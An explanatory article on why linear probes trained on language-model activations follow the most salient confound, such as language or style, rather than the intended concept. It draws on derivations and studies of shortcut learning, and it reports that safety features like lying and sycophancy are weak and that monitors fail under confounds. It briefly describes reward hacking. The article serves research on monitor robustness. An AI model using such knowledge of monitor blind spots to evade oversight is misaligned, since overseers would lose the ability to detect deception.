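# Why trained probes follow the most salient correlate of a label

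## Linear probes, labels and confounds

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, using labeled examples, to detect some property of what the network is processing, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Suppose researchers train a probe to tell code from prose, but in the training set all the code has Spanish comments, variable names and surrounding text, and all the prose is in English. The probe may well separate the two classes perfectly, even on new passages from the same collection. But it then labels an English programming tutorial "prose" and a newspaper article in Spanish "code", because it has learned to detect Spanish. In experiments with data of this kind, probes do tend to detect the language rather than the difference between code and prose.

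Every label in that training set is correct, but the labels fit two properties equally well. What the probe learns depends on the training procedure and on how strongly each property shows in the activations. Linear probes are simple enough that we can work out much of this dependence by hand.

This problem now matters in practice because probes serve as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed such probes in user-facing versions of its language model Gemini. They need very little extra compute because they read activations the model already computes. However, probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, and correlations can also change between training and use. Demand for such monitors is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,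 2026) reports a worry at Anthropic that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor that reads only text.

### How a probe gets its direction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, often several thousand. This list is the activation, a vector x. A linear probe consists of a direction w in the same space and a threshold. Its score for an activation is the dot product w·x, which is calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w and adding up the results. If the score is above the threshold, the probe classifies the property as present. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) scores each token by w·h + b, where h is the activation, and counts a positive result as a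 sign of harmfulness or dishonesty. The constant b is the threshold with its sign reversed. A probe can classify a whole prompt by averaging over the tokens, as Kramár and colleagues do with their plainest probes. Training adjusts only w and the threshold and leaves the language model unchanged.

An estimator is a procedure that turns labelled examples into a w. Write the label as y = +1 for examples with the property and y = −1 for examples without it, and put the threshold at zero. The product y(w·x) is then the margin of an example, which is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. Logistic regression, probably the most familiar estimator, picks the w that minimises the average over the training examples of

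log(1 + exp(−y(w·x))).

At a margin of 3 this loss is about 0.05, and at a margin of −3 it is about 3.05. So mistakes are expensive and comfortable successes cost almost nothing, though never quite nothing. (Many papers call the same loss cross-entropy.)

A max-margin classifier uses the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If the classes overlap, no such w exists, and the usual alternative is to minimize the hinge loss, which penalizes an example only by the amount its margin falls short of 1. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains its probes with this loss.

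The difference-in-means probe sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones, which requires no optimisation.

### Confounds and shortcuts

The concept is the property a probe is meant to detect, and the label y records it. A confound is another property, s = +1 or −1, that correlates with the label in the training data. In the opening example, the concept is code and the confound is Spanish. Machine-learning papers more often use the term "spurious correlations", as in the title of *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). A probe can pick up a confound that the network doesn't use, as long as the activations carry it.

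The agreement rate ρ is the share of training examples in which the confound has the same sign as the label. The two are uncorrelated at ρ = 0.5 and perfectly confounded at ρ = 1, as with the Spanish code and English prose. A conflict case is an example in which the concept and the confound point to opposite labels, such as English code or Spanish prose. At ρ = 0.9, one training example in ten is a conflict case.

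A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution because it relies on a confound. The idea predates the current interest in probes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups under this name a range of failures that different fields had described in other terms, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

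In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere. At least three features would have solved the original task: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. The researchers conclude that no network could have inferred from those pictures which rule its makers intended.

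The same goes for the test pictures, if they come from the same source. This is the reason why accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that one sets aside before training, does not expose a shortcut. Split the held-out set into examples where the confound agrees with the label and conflict cases. Then

accuracy = ρ × (accuracy on agreeing examples) + (1 − ρ) × (accuracy on conflict cases).

A randomly held-out set has the same ρ as the training set, apart from sampling error. If ρ = 1, the second term is zero, and a perfect detector of Spanish gets the same accuracy as a perfect detector of code, however large the held-out set. If ρ = 0.98, the detector of Spanish gets 98 percent, which is high enough that few people would look for a flaw. On a new source in which half the code and half the prose is Spanish, it would get 50 percent. Accuracy on the conflict cases alone would reveal the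 shortcut, but to measure it, researchers must already have thought of the confound and have some conflict cases to test on.

A very high score can even be a sign that a probe has learned a confound. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, trained a probe to read the colour of node A in a diagram from the activations for single image patches. The probe scored 100 percent on patches that contained coloured nodes, but it was predicting the colour of the patch without determining whether the patch showed node A. Patch colour correlated with the right answer in the training data. To prevent this, the study added diagrams that had no node A, labelled "not applicable", so that patch colour alone was no longer enough to predict the label.

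The probe's weight vector w is hard to read directly because it contains several thousand numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. *GateWatch* (2026) identifies this density as the reason linear probes' decisions are hard to interpret. A more promising check is to see which texts score highest. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, does this for a difference-in-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. The direction is meant to track reward hacking, in which a model games the check on its work without doing the task. To find out whether it represented a real concept or a spurious correlation, Goodfire's researchers searched internet text for the highest-scoring passages. One was about computers built to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about a network that cheated by hiding information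 it would need later. These results are decent evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but weaker evidence that it is related to nothing else, because a direction that mixed cheating with a second property could give much the same passages the highest scores.

Probes usually learn a mixture of the concept and the confound. They differ somewhat from the networks that Geirhos and colleagues wrote about, which learn their features during training and may never learn the intended one. A probe only chooses a direction in x, where the frozen network has already encoded both code and language. That direction can point along the concept, along the confound, or anywhere in between.

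### A model with two features

To see which direction an estimator chooses, it helps to have an example small enough to solve by hand. Let the activation for each training example be

x = y·c + s·k + noise.

Here c is the concept direction, a vector that is added when the example has the concept and subtracted when it does not. The vector k is added or subtracted in the same way for the confound. The two labels are equally common, and s equals y in a fraction ρ of the examples. The noise is everything else about a passage that affects its activation.

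For the numbers, let c have length 1 and k have length 3, and let the two be orthogonal, that is, at right angles. Let the noise be Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. These are invented values that keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody measured them on Spanish code. With one axis along c and the other along k, the training examples fall into four clouds:

| Group | y | s | Centre of the cloud | Share of the training data |
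|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | +1 | +1 | (1, 3) | ρ/2 |
| English prose | −1 | −1 | (−1, −3) | ρ/2 |
| English code (conflict) | +1 | −1 | (1, −3) | (1 − ρ)/2 |
| Spanish prose (conflict) | −1 | +1 | (−1, 3) | (1 − ρ)/2 |

The mean gap of a feature is the difference between the average activation with it and the average activation without it. When the other feature is balanced, the mean gap is 2c for code, the concept, and 2k for Spanish, the confound. These have lengths 2 and 6, so Spanish moves the activations three times as far as code does. The length of the mean gap is only the first candidate for measuring salience, because if salience means how strongly a feature attracts a given estimator, it may differ between estimators.

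Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study almost the same model. They multiply the confound by a factor B greater than 1, where the running example has 3, and leave the concept at size 1. They call the conflict cases the "leftover" group, because a rule that uses only the confound gets everything else right. The one real difference is that their noise is in separate coordinates and never blurs the concept or the confound, whereas here it blurs both a little.

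Real activations are messier than this model. Code may shift them differently in a Spanish passage than in an English one, two feature directions are seldom exactly at right angles, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which matters a good deal for estimators that take the variation into account. But in the model, as in real activations, a good probe is available and other probes can also fit the training data. A probe that points exactly along c has a score of +1 or −1 plus noise with standard deviation 0.2. It makes a mistake only when the noise is five standard deviations out, which happens about three times in ten million, so no probe needs k. A probe that points exactly along k is right in a fraction ρ of cases.

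For any w in between, the score splits into parts:

w·x = y(w·c) + s(w·k) + w·noise.

Multiplying by y gives the margin, which, apart from the noise, is w·c + w·k on the agreeing examples and w·c − w·k on the conflict cases. The confound therefore raises the margin on the agreeing examples by as much as it lowers it on the conflict cases, and a probe gets the conflict cases wrong when w·k is larger than w·c. Since k is three times as long as c, this happens even when w has length 1 and points halfway between the two directions, giving the concept and the confound equal weight. Its margin is then about 2.8 on the agreeing examples and about −1.4 on the conflict cases, so it gets practically all of the conflict cases wrong. To get them right, w needs a component along c more than three times as large as its component along k, which means it can tilt from c towards k by no more than about 18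 degrees.

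## Two features that always occur together: which one the probe follows

When all the code in the training set is Spanish and all the prose is English, ρ = 1 and the data contains neither conflict group (English code or Spanish prose). The probe then tilts about 72 degrees away from c, four times the largest tilt at which it still gets the conflict cases right. A few lines of algebra show why.

### Why the probe contains both features

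If s always equals y, the model for a training activation simplifies to

x = y·c + y·k + noise = y·(c + k) + noise.

The average activation for code is c + k and the average for prose is −(c + k), so the class means differ by 2(c + k). A difference-in-means probe uses this difference as its w. The length of w doesn't affect which side of the threshold an example falls on, so we can drop the factor of 2 and write w = c + k, which is (1, 3) in the running example.

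Logistic regression finds the same direction. If w has an extra component at right angles to c + k, the average margin stays the same, but the added noise spreads the margins out. Logistic loss rises faster below any given margin than it falls above it, so this spread increases the average loss. With enough training data, the best w therefore has no such component. If we ignore the noise, the max-margin classifier is the shortest w that gives both cloud centres a margin of 1. This is (c + k)/|c + k|², or (0.1, 0.3), which also points along c + k. In a small training set, chance differences between examples will push the probe somewhat off this line, but not consistently towards the concept.

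Now take a conflict case, English code, whose activation is c − k plus noise. Its score is

(c + k)·(c − k) = |c|² − c·k + k·c − |k|² = |c|² − |k|².

The two middle terms cancel even if c and k are not at right angles. With lengths 1 and 3, the score is 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies English code as prose. These are the scores at the centre of each cloud for three possible probes:

| Group | Pure concept probe, w = c | Pure confound probe, w = k | Trained probe, w = c + k |
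|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| English prose | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| English code (conflict) | 1 | −9 | −8 |
| Spanish prose (conflict) | −1 | 9 | 8 |

The noise in the trained probe's score has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so −8 is more than twelve standard deviations on the wrong side of the threshold. In general, the probe classifies conflict cases by the feature with the longer mean gap. If k were only 1.1 times as long as c, the probe would get about 76 percent of conflict cases wrong, and at 1.3 times as long it would get 98 percent wrong. So although the direction always mixes both features, a modest difference in length is enough to make nearly all the classifications follow one of them.

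As before, accuracy on data with ρ = 1 does not reveal the shortcut. With many millions of examples, the three probes in the table might differ in accuracy, but the wrong one would score highest. The concept probe makes a mistake when the noise is five standard deviations out, the confound probe at fifteen, and the mixture at nearly sixteen.

A more general argument doesn't depend on the numbers. Suppose a second researcher wants to detect Spanish and collects the same passages. This researcher would give them the same labels, +1 for Spanish code and −1 for English prose. The two training sets are then identical, so any procedure that uses only activations and labels must give both researchers the same probe, and at most one of them can get the probe they wanted.

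### Contests between 37 features

The algebra assumes that features add up and that the noise is equal in every direction. A 2026 study tested how well such assumptions fit real text, using 37 features that a passage can have or lack. Some are stylistic, such as hedging or writing in Spanish, and others are marks that a program can insert, such as a random string of characters or a houseplant emoji. Several matter for safety, such as lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim instead of correcting it).

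For each pair of features, the study built the same four cells as in the running example. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage belonged in its cell. Both classes used the same list of topics, so topic did not predict the label. The probes were trained on two opposite cells, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested on the two conflict cells. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and all four cells were possible for 663 of them. Each of these pairs allowed two contests, because a probe could also be trained on English code against Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and the main probes read activations averaged over all the tokens of a passage.

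The study measured each result in log-odds. If a classifier gives a class probability p, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Zero nats means even odds, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 5 nats is about 150 to 1 and 10 nats is about 22,000 to 1. The margin of a contest is the average log-odds favouring one feature over the other in the two conflict cells.

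A single number per feature, which the study calls the feature's strength, predicts these margins well. The predicted margin of a contest is strength A minus strength B, much as Elo ratings predict results in chess. To test this, the study fitted the strengths on all pairs but one and then predicted the remaining pair. For probes, the predictions accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the margins (R² = 0.85) and picked the right winner 96.5 percent of the time. The results were also almost perfectly transitive, since A beat C in 99.7 percent of the cases where A beat B and B beat C.

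We would expect this from the derivation. The conflict score |c|² − |k|² is a difference between two numbers, one for each feature, so we can treat each squared length as that feature's strength. The probe follows the feature with the longer vector, which makes the ranking transitive. The algebra also implies that reversing the correlation in the training data shouldn't matter. If we train on English code against Spanish prose, the probe points along c − k, and its score on Spanish code is again |c|² − |k|². In the study, reversing the correlation did change which feature won for a few pairs, but almost only when the classifier was a fine-tuned model.

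As a more direct check, the study measured each feature's mean gap with all four cells balanced, so that the other feature cancelled out. The length of the gap was a good guide to the feature's strength in probes, even for odd features such as the random string and text in capitals. The relationship isn't exact, because averaging over tokens discards information and real features don't quite add up. Strength should also grow with the square of the gap, so a plot of one against the other is slightly curved. The margins in the two conflict cells differed by a median of 1.3 nats, whereas under the additive model they would be equal. Still, the mean gap seems to be a good measure of salience for a probe trained on averaged activations and perfectly confounded data.

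Some simpler explanations did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53 percent of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. A predictor based only on which words occurred was right about 67 percent of the time, but this result is hard to interpret because Spanish and code have their own vocabularies.

The ranking barely changed from one model to another. On 100 pairs covering all the features, the order of strengths in Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the order in four other models, where 1 would mean the same order. One of the four was about 19 times larger than Qwen3-1.7B, and two came from other developers, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training. However, it did not extend neatly to a harder setting, in which six features were correlated with six classes.

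### Which features are weak

Leetspeak (words spelled with digits in place of some letters) and language were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for probes used to monitor for behavior such as lying. Suppose all the examples of lying in a training set come from one source and are written in a more casual style than the honest ones. If casual style is the stronger feature, the probe will probably flag casual honest answers and miss formal lies.

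Choosing a different layer helps only a little. Language was strong in the early layers and especially in the late ones, but much weaker in the middle. Whether a passage argued for a thesis showed the opposite pattern. Harmfulness and refusal shifted somewhat in rank in the middle layers, while lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom in every layer. The safety features were still mostly weak in Qwen3.6-27B, though harmfulness was stronger there relative to other features.

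Lying is probably a weak feature here because falsehood moves these averaged activations less than style or language does. Averaging can also dilute a lie, which may show up in only a few tokens, while Spanish affects every token in a passage. But the probe's results hardly changed when the study tried passages in which every sentence was an outrageous lie, so dilution can't be the main reason.

When fine-tuning adjusted the weights of the language model itself, one number per feature still predicted the winner in 92.4 percent of pairs, but the mean gap predicted that number much less well than it did for probes. Inserted marks such as the random string were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The study didn't establish why. One clue is that the mean gap at the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer, had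 a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength, compared with 0.63 for the passage average. Perhaps a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to a single informative word, which a probe on averaged activations cannot do. Fine-tuning was also less stable. When two features were about equally strong, around 40 percent of runs ended with a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

### What moves the result

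Telling the model which feature is meant often got fine-tuning to follow that feature instead of the wrong one, but it did little for probes. The study put an instruction before each passage, for example to classify it by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. Because the instruction came first, it could have affected the activations for every later token. But the activations for the passage barely changed, so the probe had nearly the same data as before.

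Making the weaker feature more intense also did little to shift probes towards it. The margin moved in that feature's favour by an average of 0.22 nats, when margins were routinely between 5 and 20 nats, and the winner changed in only one of the 663 probe contests. The same treatment moved fine-tuned models by about 3.7 nats on average and reversed 58 percent of the near-ties. In the running example, stronger wording would shift a probe only if it made c longer, and apparently it hardly does.

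Changing the training data had a larger effect. The study added counterexamples, conflict cases whose labels follow the weaker, intended feature. These break the perfect correlation, so ρ falls below 1. For both probes and fine-tuned models, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training set. A pure difference-in-means probe would respond to the share, because it only uses averages. This suggests that logistic regression gives extra weight to examples it gets wrong, and that the c + k formula is not enough when the correlation is imperfect.

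A related remedy is to add one whole conflict cell to the training data. In the running example, this could be training on Spanish code, English prose and English code, then testing on Spanish prose. Across the 663 pairs, adding the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and in 69 percent of cases the classifier then got the fourth cell right. The remedy failed systematically when the wrong feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. Most failures involved safety behaviours such as lying. When the confound was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, the third cell made almost no difference.

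Adding one cell can be too little, as the running example shows. If half the code examples are Spanish and half English, their average is (1, 0), while the average for prose is still (−1, −3). A difference-in-means probe then has w = (2, 3), and the natural threshold is halfway between the averages, at a score of −4.5. Spanish prose, at (−1, 3), scores 7 and still counts as code. The third cell reduces the tilt towards k from 72 degrees to 56, which is far from enough. For this estimator, the remedy works only if k is less than about 1.15 times as long as c. A max-margin classifier would do much better on these three clouds, and the study's probes probably lie somewhere in between. They used logistic regression with a strong penalty on long weight vectors, which makes it behave more like difference in means.

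The study's author designed the experiments and wrote the report, but an automated research system and an AI coding tool ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks consisted mainly of reading the system's reports, running an automated reviewer and confirming on a sample that the code reproduced the main numbers. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80 percent chance of being correct. The author worries most about how the passages were generated, having only spot-checked them.

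These doubts least affect the link between strength and mean gap, because that link agrees with a derivation that doesn't depend on the data. They matter more for the low rank of lying and sycophancy. If a language model writes feeble or unnatural lies, "lying" in the study may be weaker than lying in practice, although the test with outrageous lies is some evidence against this.

### Predictive value and availability

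Both features matched the training labels perfectly in all the two-cell contests, so a difference in predictive value cannot explain why training favored one of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label, which is ρ for the confound. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature.

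To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data with a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature, each a noisy version of the label. They multiplied each feature by an amplification factor and added it to a 100-dimensional input along its own random direction. In other experiments, they made the core feature less available by first passing it through random nonlinear layers. Trained deep networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. In one setting, the networks were biased towards the shortcut when it had 64 times the amplification of the core feature, even though it matched the label only 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the core feature.

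The same happened with photographs of birds in front of land or water. When Hermann and colleagues removed the background's colour or patches of the background, an image classifier relied more on the bird, although the background predicted the labels as well as before.

For linear models, however, the paper reports very little bias, and one of its theorems states that linear networks have none. These results are compatible with the finding that the longer mean gap wins, because the experiments and the theorem each address a different question. In the experiments, amplifying a feature multiplies its noise along with its signal, so the feature stands out no more clearly against its own noise. In the running example, by contrast, the noise is 0.2 in every direction however long k is. The linear networks in the experiments also minimised squared error, which favours a direction that compensates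 for such differences in noise.

The theorem concerns the limit in which examples of the same class hardly vary. In this limit, the paper's formula for the linear case gives a function that points along the class mean, c + k. The theorem measures bias by rescaling a feature in the target while keeping the network's basic functions fixed. A linear network has only one such function in this limit, so rescaling can change the function's size but not its shape, and the measured bias is zero. But this function still gives |c|² − |k|² on a conflict case, so a linear probe can be unbiased in the theorem's sense and still classify by language.

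Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) extend the idea of availability to real datasets in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They measure how well a proposed labelling fits the main patterns in a table of the network's similarity scores for each pair of training examples. In an image classifier pretrained on other pictures, labels based on the shortcut were more available than the true labels, even though they were less predictive.

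For a linear probe, the similarity of two examples is just the dot product of their activations, and the definition then becomes much simpler. If g is a labelling of +1s and −1s with equal numbers of each, its availability is proportional to

|average of g·x|²,

and this average is half the mean gap for g. So for linear probes, the definition that Lim and colleagues give ranks features by the squared length of their mean gaps, which is the same quantity as the strength in the derivation. On a balanced set of all four groups, Spanish would be nine times as available as code. One needs the balanced set to see this, because in perfectly confounded data "Spanish" and "code" are the same labelling and must have the same availability.

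### Several correlates at once, and the XOR argument

The derivation also works for more than two features. If several confounds k₁, k₂ and so on all match the label in training, the class means differ along their sum, and the probe becomes w = c + k₁ + k₂ + …. Suppose that all these directions are at right angles and that some of the confounds later come apart from the label. The margin is then

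|c|² + (squared lengths of the confounds that still agree) − (squared lengths of those that now disagree).

Five confounds that are each half as long as c have a combined squared length 1.25 times that of c. No single one could outweigh the concept, but together they would if all five changed at once. This can easily happen when a probe is trained on data from one source and used on another, because a change of source often changes many properties at once.

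*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) discusses a more worrying version of this argument, which the researcher Sam Marks put forward in 2024. It uses the logical operation XOR, where "a XOR b" is true when exactly one of a and b is true. Suppose a means that a statement is true, b means that it contains the word "not", and we train a probe for truth only on statements without "not". Since b is always false in training, a XOR b has the same value as a for every example. If the network's activations also carry a XOR b along some direction, this feature is a perfect confound in training, but it has the opposite value to a on statements with "not".

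Marks assumed that the directions for a, b and a XOR b are at right angles and that activations vary equally along each. Logistic regression then learns the sum of the directions for a and a XOR b. When b becomes true, the two contributions cancel, and the probe is right only half the time. In the notation used here, w = c + q, and the margin on the new statements is |c|² − |q|², which is zero if the lengths are equal. This case differs from the Spanish code because b does not vary in the training data, so looking for properties that correlate with the label would not reveal it. If networks strongly represented the XORs of all their features, a probe could fail after any change in its inputs, even one that seemed irrelevant.

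Marks found evidence, contrary to expectation, that networks carry such features even when they seem to have no use for them. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, and statements about the locations of cities. Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Probes could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" was true. It is hard to see why a model would need to know this. When Marks shuffled the network's weights, probes could no longer detect the combination better than a simpler rule would, so training seems to produce it.

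But the same experiments cast doubt on the prediction that probes should fail everywhere. A truth probe that Marks trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, probably because most XOR features are present but weak. The basic features appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while the XOR of "Alice" and "not" became visible only from the sixth onwards. If q is half as long as c, the margin falls from 1.25 in training to 0.75 afterwards, but with the noise of the running example the probe would still be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

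Newgas gives a reason why XOR features might be weak in general. In a small network trained to combine pairs of inputs, a linear readout can recover either a single input or the XOR of two inputs, but the XOR needs larger weights (about 6.7 to 13.3 in size, compared with about 2.7 and 4 for a single input). Most training procedures penalise large weights and so usually favour the single input, though some settings and some kinds of penalty can reverse this. This is a toy model, but it fits the results for "Alice" and "Bob".

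The objection does not cover every case, because some XOR-like features are strong, and truth and negation are the best-documented example. Marks found that probes transferred much less well from affirmative to negated statements than from "Alice:" to "Bob:". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a general direction, which separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, with a second direction, which separates affirmative statements correctly but gets negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for only about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and in the middle layers the general direction became the stronger of the two.

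If we treat these shares as squared lengths, we can use the formula to predict how a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements would do on negated ones. At layer 7 its margin would be proportional to 0.10 − 0.38, so it would get most of them wrong. At layer 12 its accuracy would be at chance, and in later layers it should mostly be right. The calculation is rough because it assumes that the two directions are at right angles and that noise is even, but it shows that the strength of an XOR feature can depend heavily on the layer.

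If researchers know the second property, they can measure both components and remove the unwanted one. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact in four forms: affirmative or negated, and true or false. It computes one truth direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones, which are proportional to c + q and c − q in the notation used here. Adding them cancels q and leaves the general truth direction, while subtracting them isolates q. Training a probe on a balanced mixture of all four forms produces the same cancellation. However, this only addresses negation. Any other property that is constant in the training data, such as language or topic, could have its own XOR feature, whose contribution could cancel only if the training data varied that property too.

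## Why logistic regression and max-margin probes use a confound they do not need

Suppose ρ is below 1, so that the training set for the code probe contains some conflict cases, and the concept still gives the right label for every passage. Probes trained to minimise their loss on such data often still rely partly on the confound, sometimes so much that they fail on new conflict cases.

One simple explanation is that when the activations represent the concept only noisily, the confound carries extra information about the label, so using it makes the probe more accurate on the training distribution. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a case in which the concept and the confound each equal the label plus Gaussian noise. The most accurate classifier uses both. As the noise on the concept shrinks to zero,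 so does the confound's share of the classifier's weight.

This explanation barely applies to the running example, where a probe that uses only the concept is wrong about three times in ten million, so using the confound as well improves accuracy by practically nothing. The probe might still use the confound because of what logistic regression does once it already classifies every training example correctly.

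### Where logistic regression ends up

A training set is linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive margin. Training sets for probes are often separable because activations have thousands of dimensions. If there are no more examples than dimensions, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the equations w·x = y have an exact solution for any labels. So a probe on activations with 4,000 dimensions can normally separate 1,000 passages even if the labels are random. With much larger training sets, separability depends on how cleanly the activations encode the label.

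On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. Doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so gradient descent, which repeatedly moves w in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, keeps making w longer. Only the direction of w matters for classification, though, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. After t steps,

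w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the max-margin classifier and the remainder grows much more slowly than log t, if it grows at all.

This happens because an example with a large margin affects w in proportion to roughly exp(−margin). If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, making w ten times longer raises the margins to 10 and 20, and the first example then has about 22,000 times as much influence as the second. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, still matter, and the direction of w becomes a weighted sum of them, as it is for the max-margin classifier.

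*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes w as growing throughout late training while its direction slowly rotates. For almost all data sets, the distance to the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion for the next halving. Regularization gives the same limit more directly. As *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains, logistic regression with a vanishingly small penalty on the length of w is equivalent to the max-margin classifier when the data is separable.

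If the classes overlap, the loss normally has a single finite minimum, and gradient descent converges to it instead of to the max-margin direction. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) distinguishes this case from the separable one. The choice of optimiser may matter too. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which rescales the step for each coordinate, had not reached the max-margin direction after two million passes through the data. But Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam has a similar bias towards it.

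### The four-point case

To find the max-margin classifier in the running example, first remove the noise, so that each of the four groups becomes a single point. Write w = (a, b), where a is the weight on the concept coordinate and b the weight on the confound coordinate. Every margin must be at least 1, which means

a + 3b ≥ 1 for Spanish code and English prose,

a − 3b ≥ 1 for English code and Spanish prose.

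Adding the two lines gives a ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w = (1, 0), which gives the confound no weight. The agreement rate doesn't appear in the constraints, so the solution is the same whether the training set has 500 conflict cases or one. With no conflict cases, the second line disappears and the solution becomes (0.1, 0.3). In this idealised setting, adding one piece of English code to a million perfectly confounded passages would therefore rotate the max-margin probe by 72 degrees and reduce the confound's weight to zero.

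The max-margin classifier ignores the confound on the four points, but classifiers trained on real data use it. Nagarajan and colleagues find this puzzling because the four points seem to capture everything essential about a misleading correlation. (Gradient descent that stops after a finite time does keep some of the confound even on the four points, an effect they call statistical skew.) Real data must therefore contain something that the four points leave out. Two candidates are examples that show the concept more weakly than others and the thousands of further dimensions in activations.

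### Weak examples and geometric skew

Suppose some passages contain only a little code, so that their concept coordinate is 0.5 instead of 1, and some prose passages are similarly weak at −0.5. Suppose also that all these weak passages are Spanish code or English prose. This is plausible when conflict cases are rare, because a small group is less likely to contain unusual examples. The binding constraints are then

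0.5a + 3b ≥ 1 for the weak agreeing passages,

a − 3b ≥ 1 for the conflict cases.

A probe that ignores language now needs a = 2 to give the weak passages a margin of 1. The shortest w that satisfies both constraints is about (1.33, 0.11), with length 1.34. This probe uses language to raise the margins of the weak passages, which lowers the margins of the conflict cases but leaves them large enough. The tilt towards k is about 5 degrees, well under the 18 degrees at which a probe starts to get typical conflict cases wrong. But the probe would misclassify any conflict case whose concept coordinate was below 0.25 in size.

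Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of imbalance geometric skew. It can be measured by comparing two weight vectors that use only the concept. The first is the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the second is the shortest w that does so for the conflict cases alone. The ratio r is the second length divided by the first. In the example above, the lengths are 2 and 1, so r = 0.5. When r is small, a w that uses only the concept is longer than it needs to be. A shorter w can use the confound for the agreeing examples and a little of the concept for the conflict cases.

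Their theorem turns this into bounds. If the confound takes the values +1 and −1, its weight v in the max-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

With r = 0.01, the confound's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the confound lowers a margin by twice that weight, so with a weight of 0.8, an example with a margin of 1 would fall to −0.6 and get the wrong label. As r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero, and so does the confound's weight. The bounds are less informative in between. At r = 0.5, they only limit the weight to at most 1. The researchers meant the bounds to show the effect of the skew, not to be tight. The full theorem also has correction terms, which are small only if the confound is large enough to be worth using.

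The theorem doesn't establish whether r is small in practice, so Nagarajan and colleagues rely on an experiment with images of handwritten digits. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough to make the digits 0 to 4 linearly separable from 5 to 9, and found that the max-margin classifier needed a longer w as the number of training images grew. A small group of conflict cases should therefore need a much shorter w than the whole training set. They suspect that w grows because larger samples include rarer and harder examples. When they added a confound and reversed it in the test images, test accuracy fell steadily as the confound's correlation with the label in the training data increased.

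The running example has very little of this skew in two dimensions. With 900 agreeing passages and 100 conflict cases, the weakest agreeing passage would typically have a concept coordinate of about 0.36, and the weakest conflict case about 0.50. The max-margin probe then tilts by only about a degree. Geometric skew seriously harms the probe only if some agreeing examples are much harder than any of the conflict cases.

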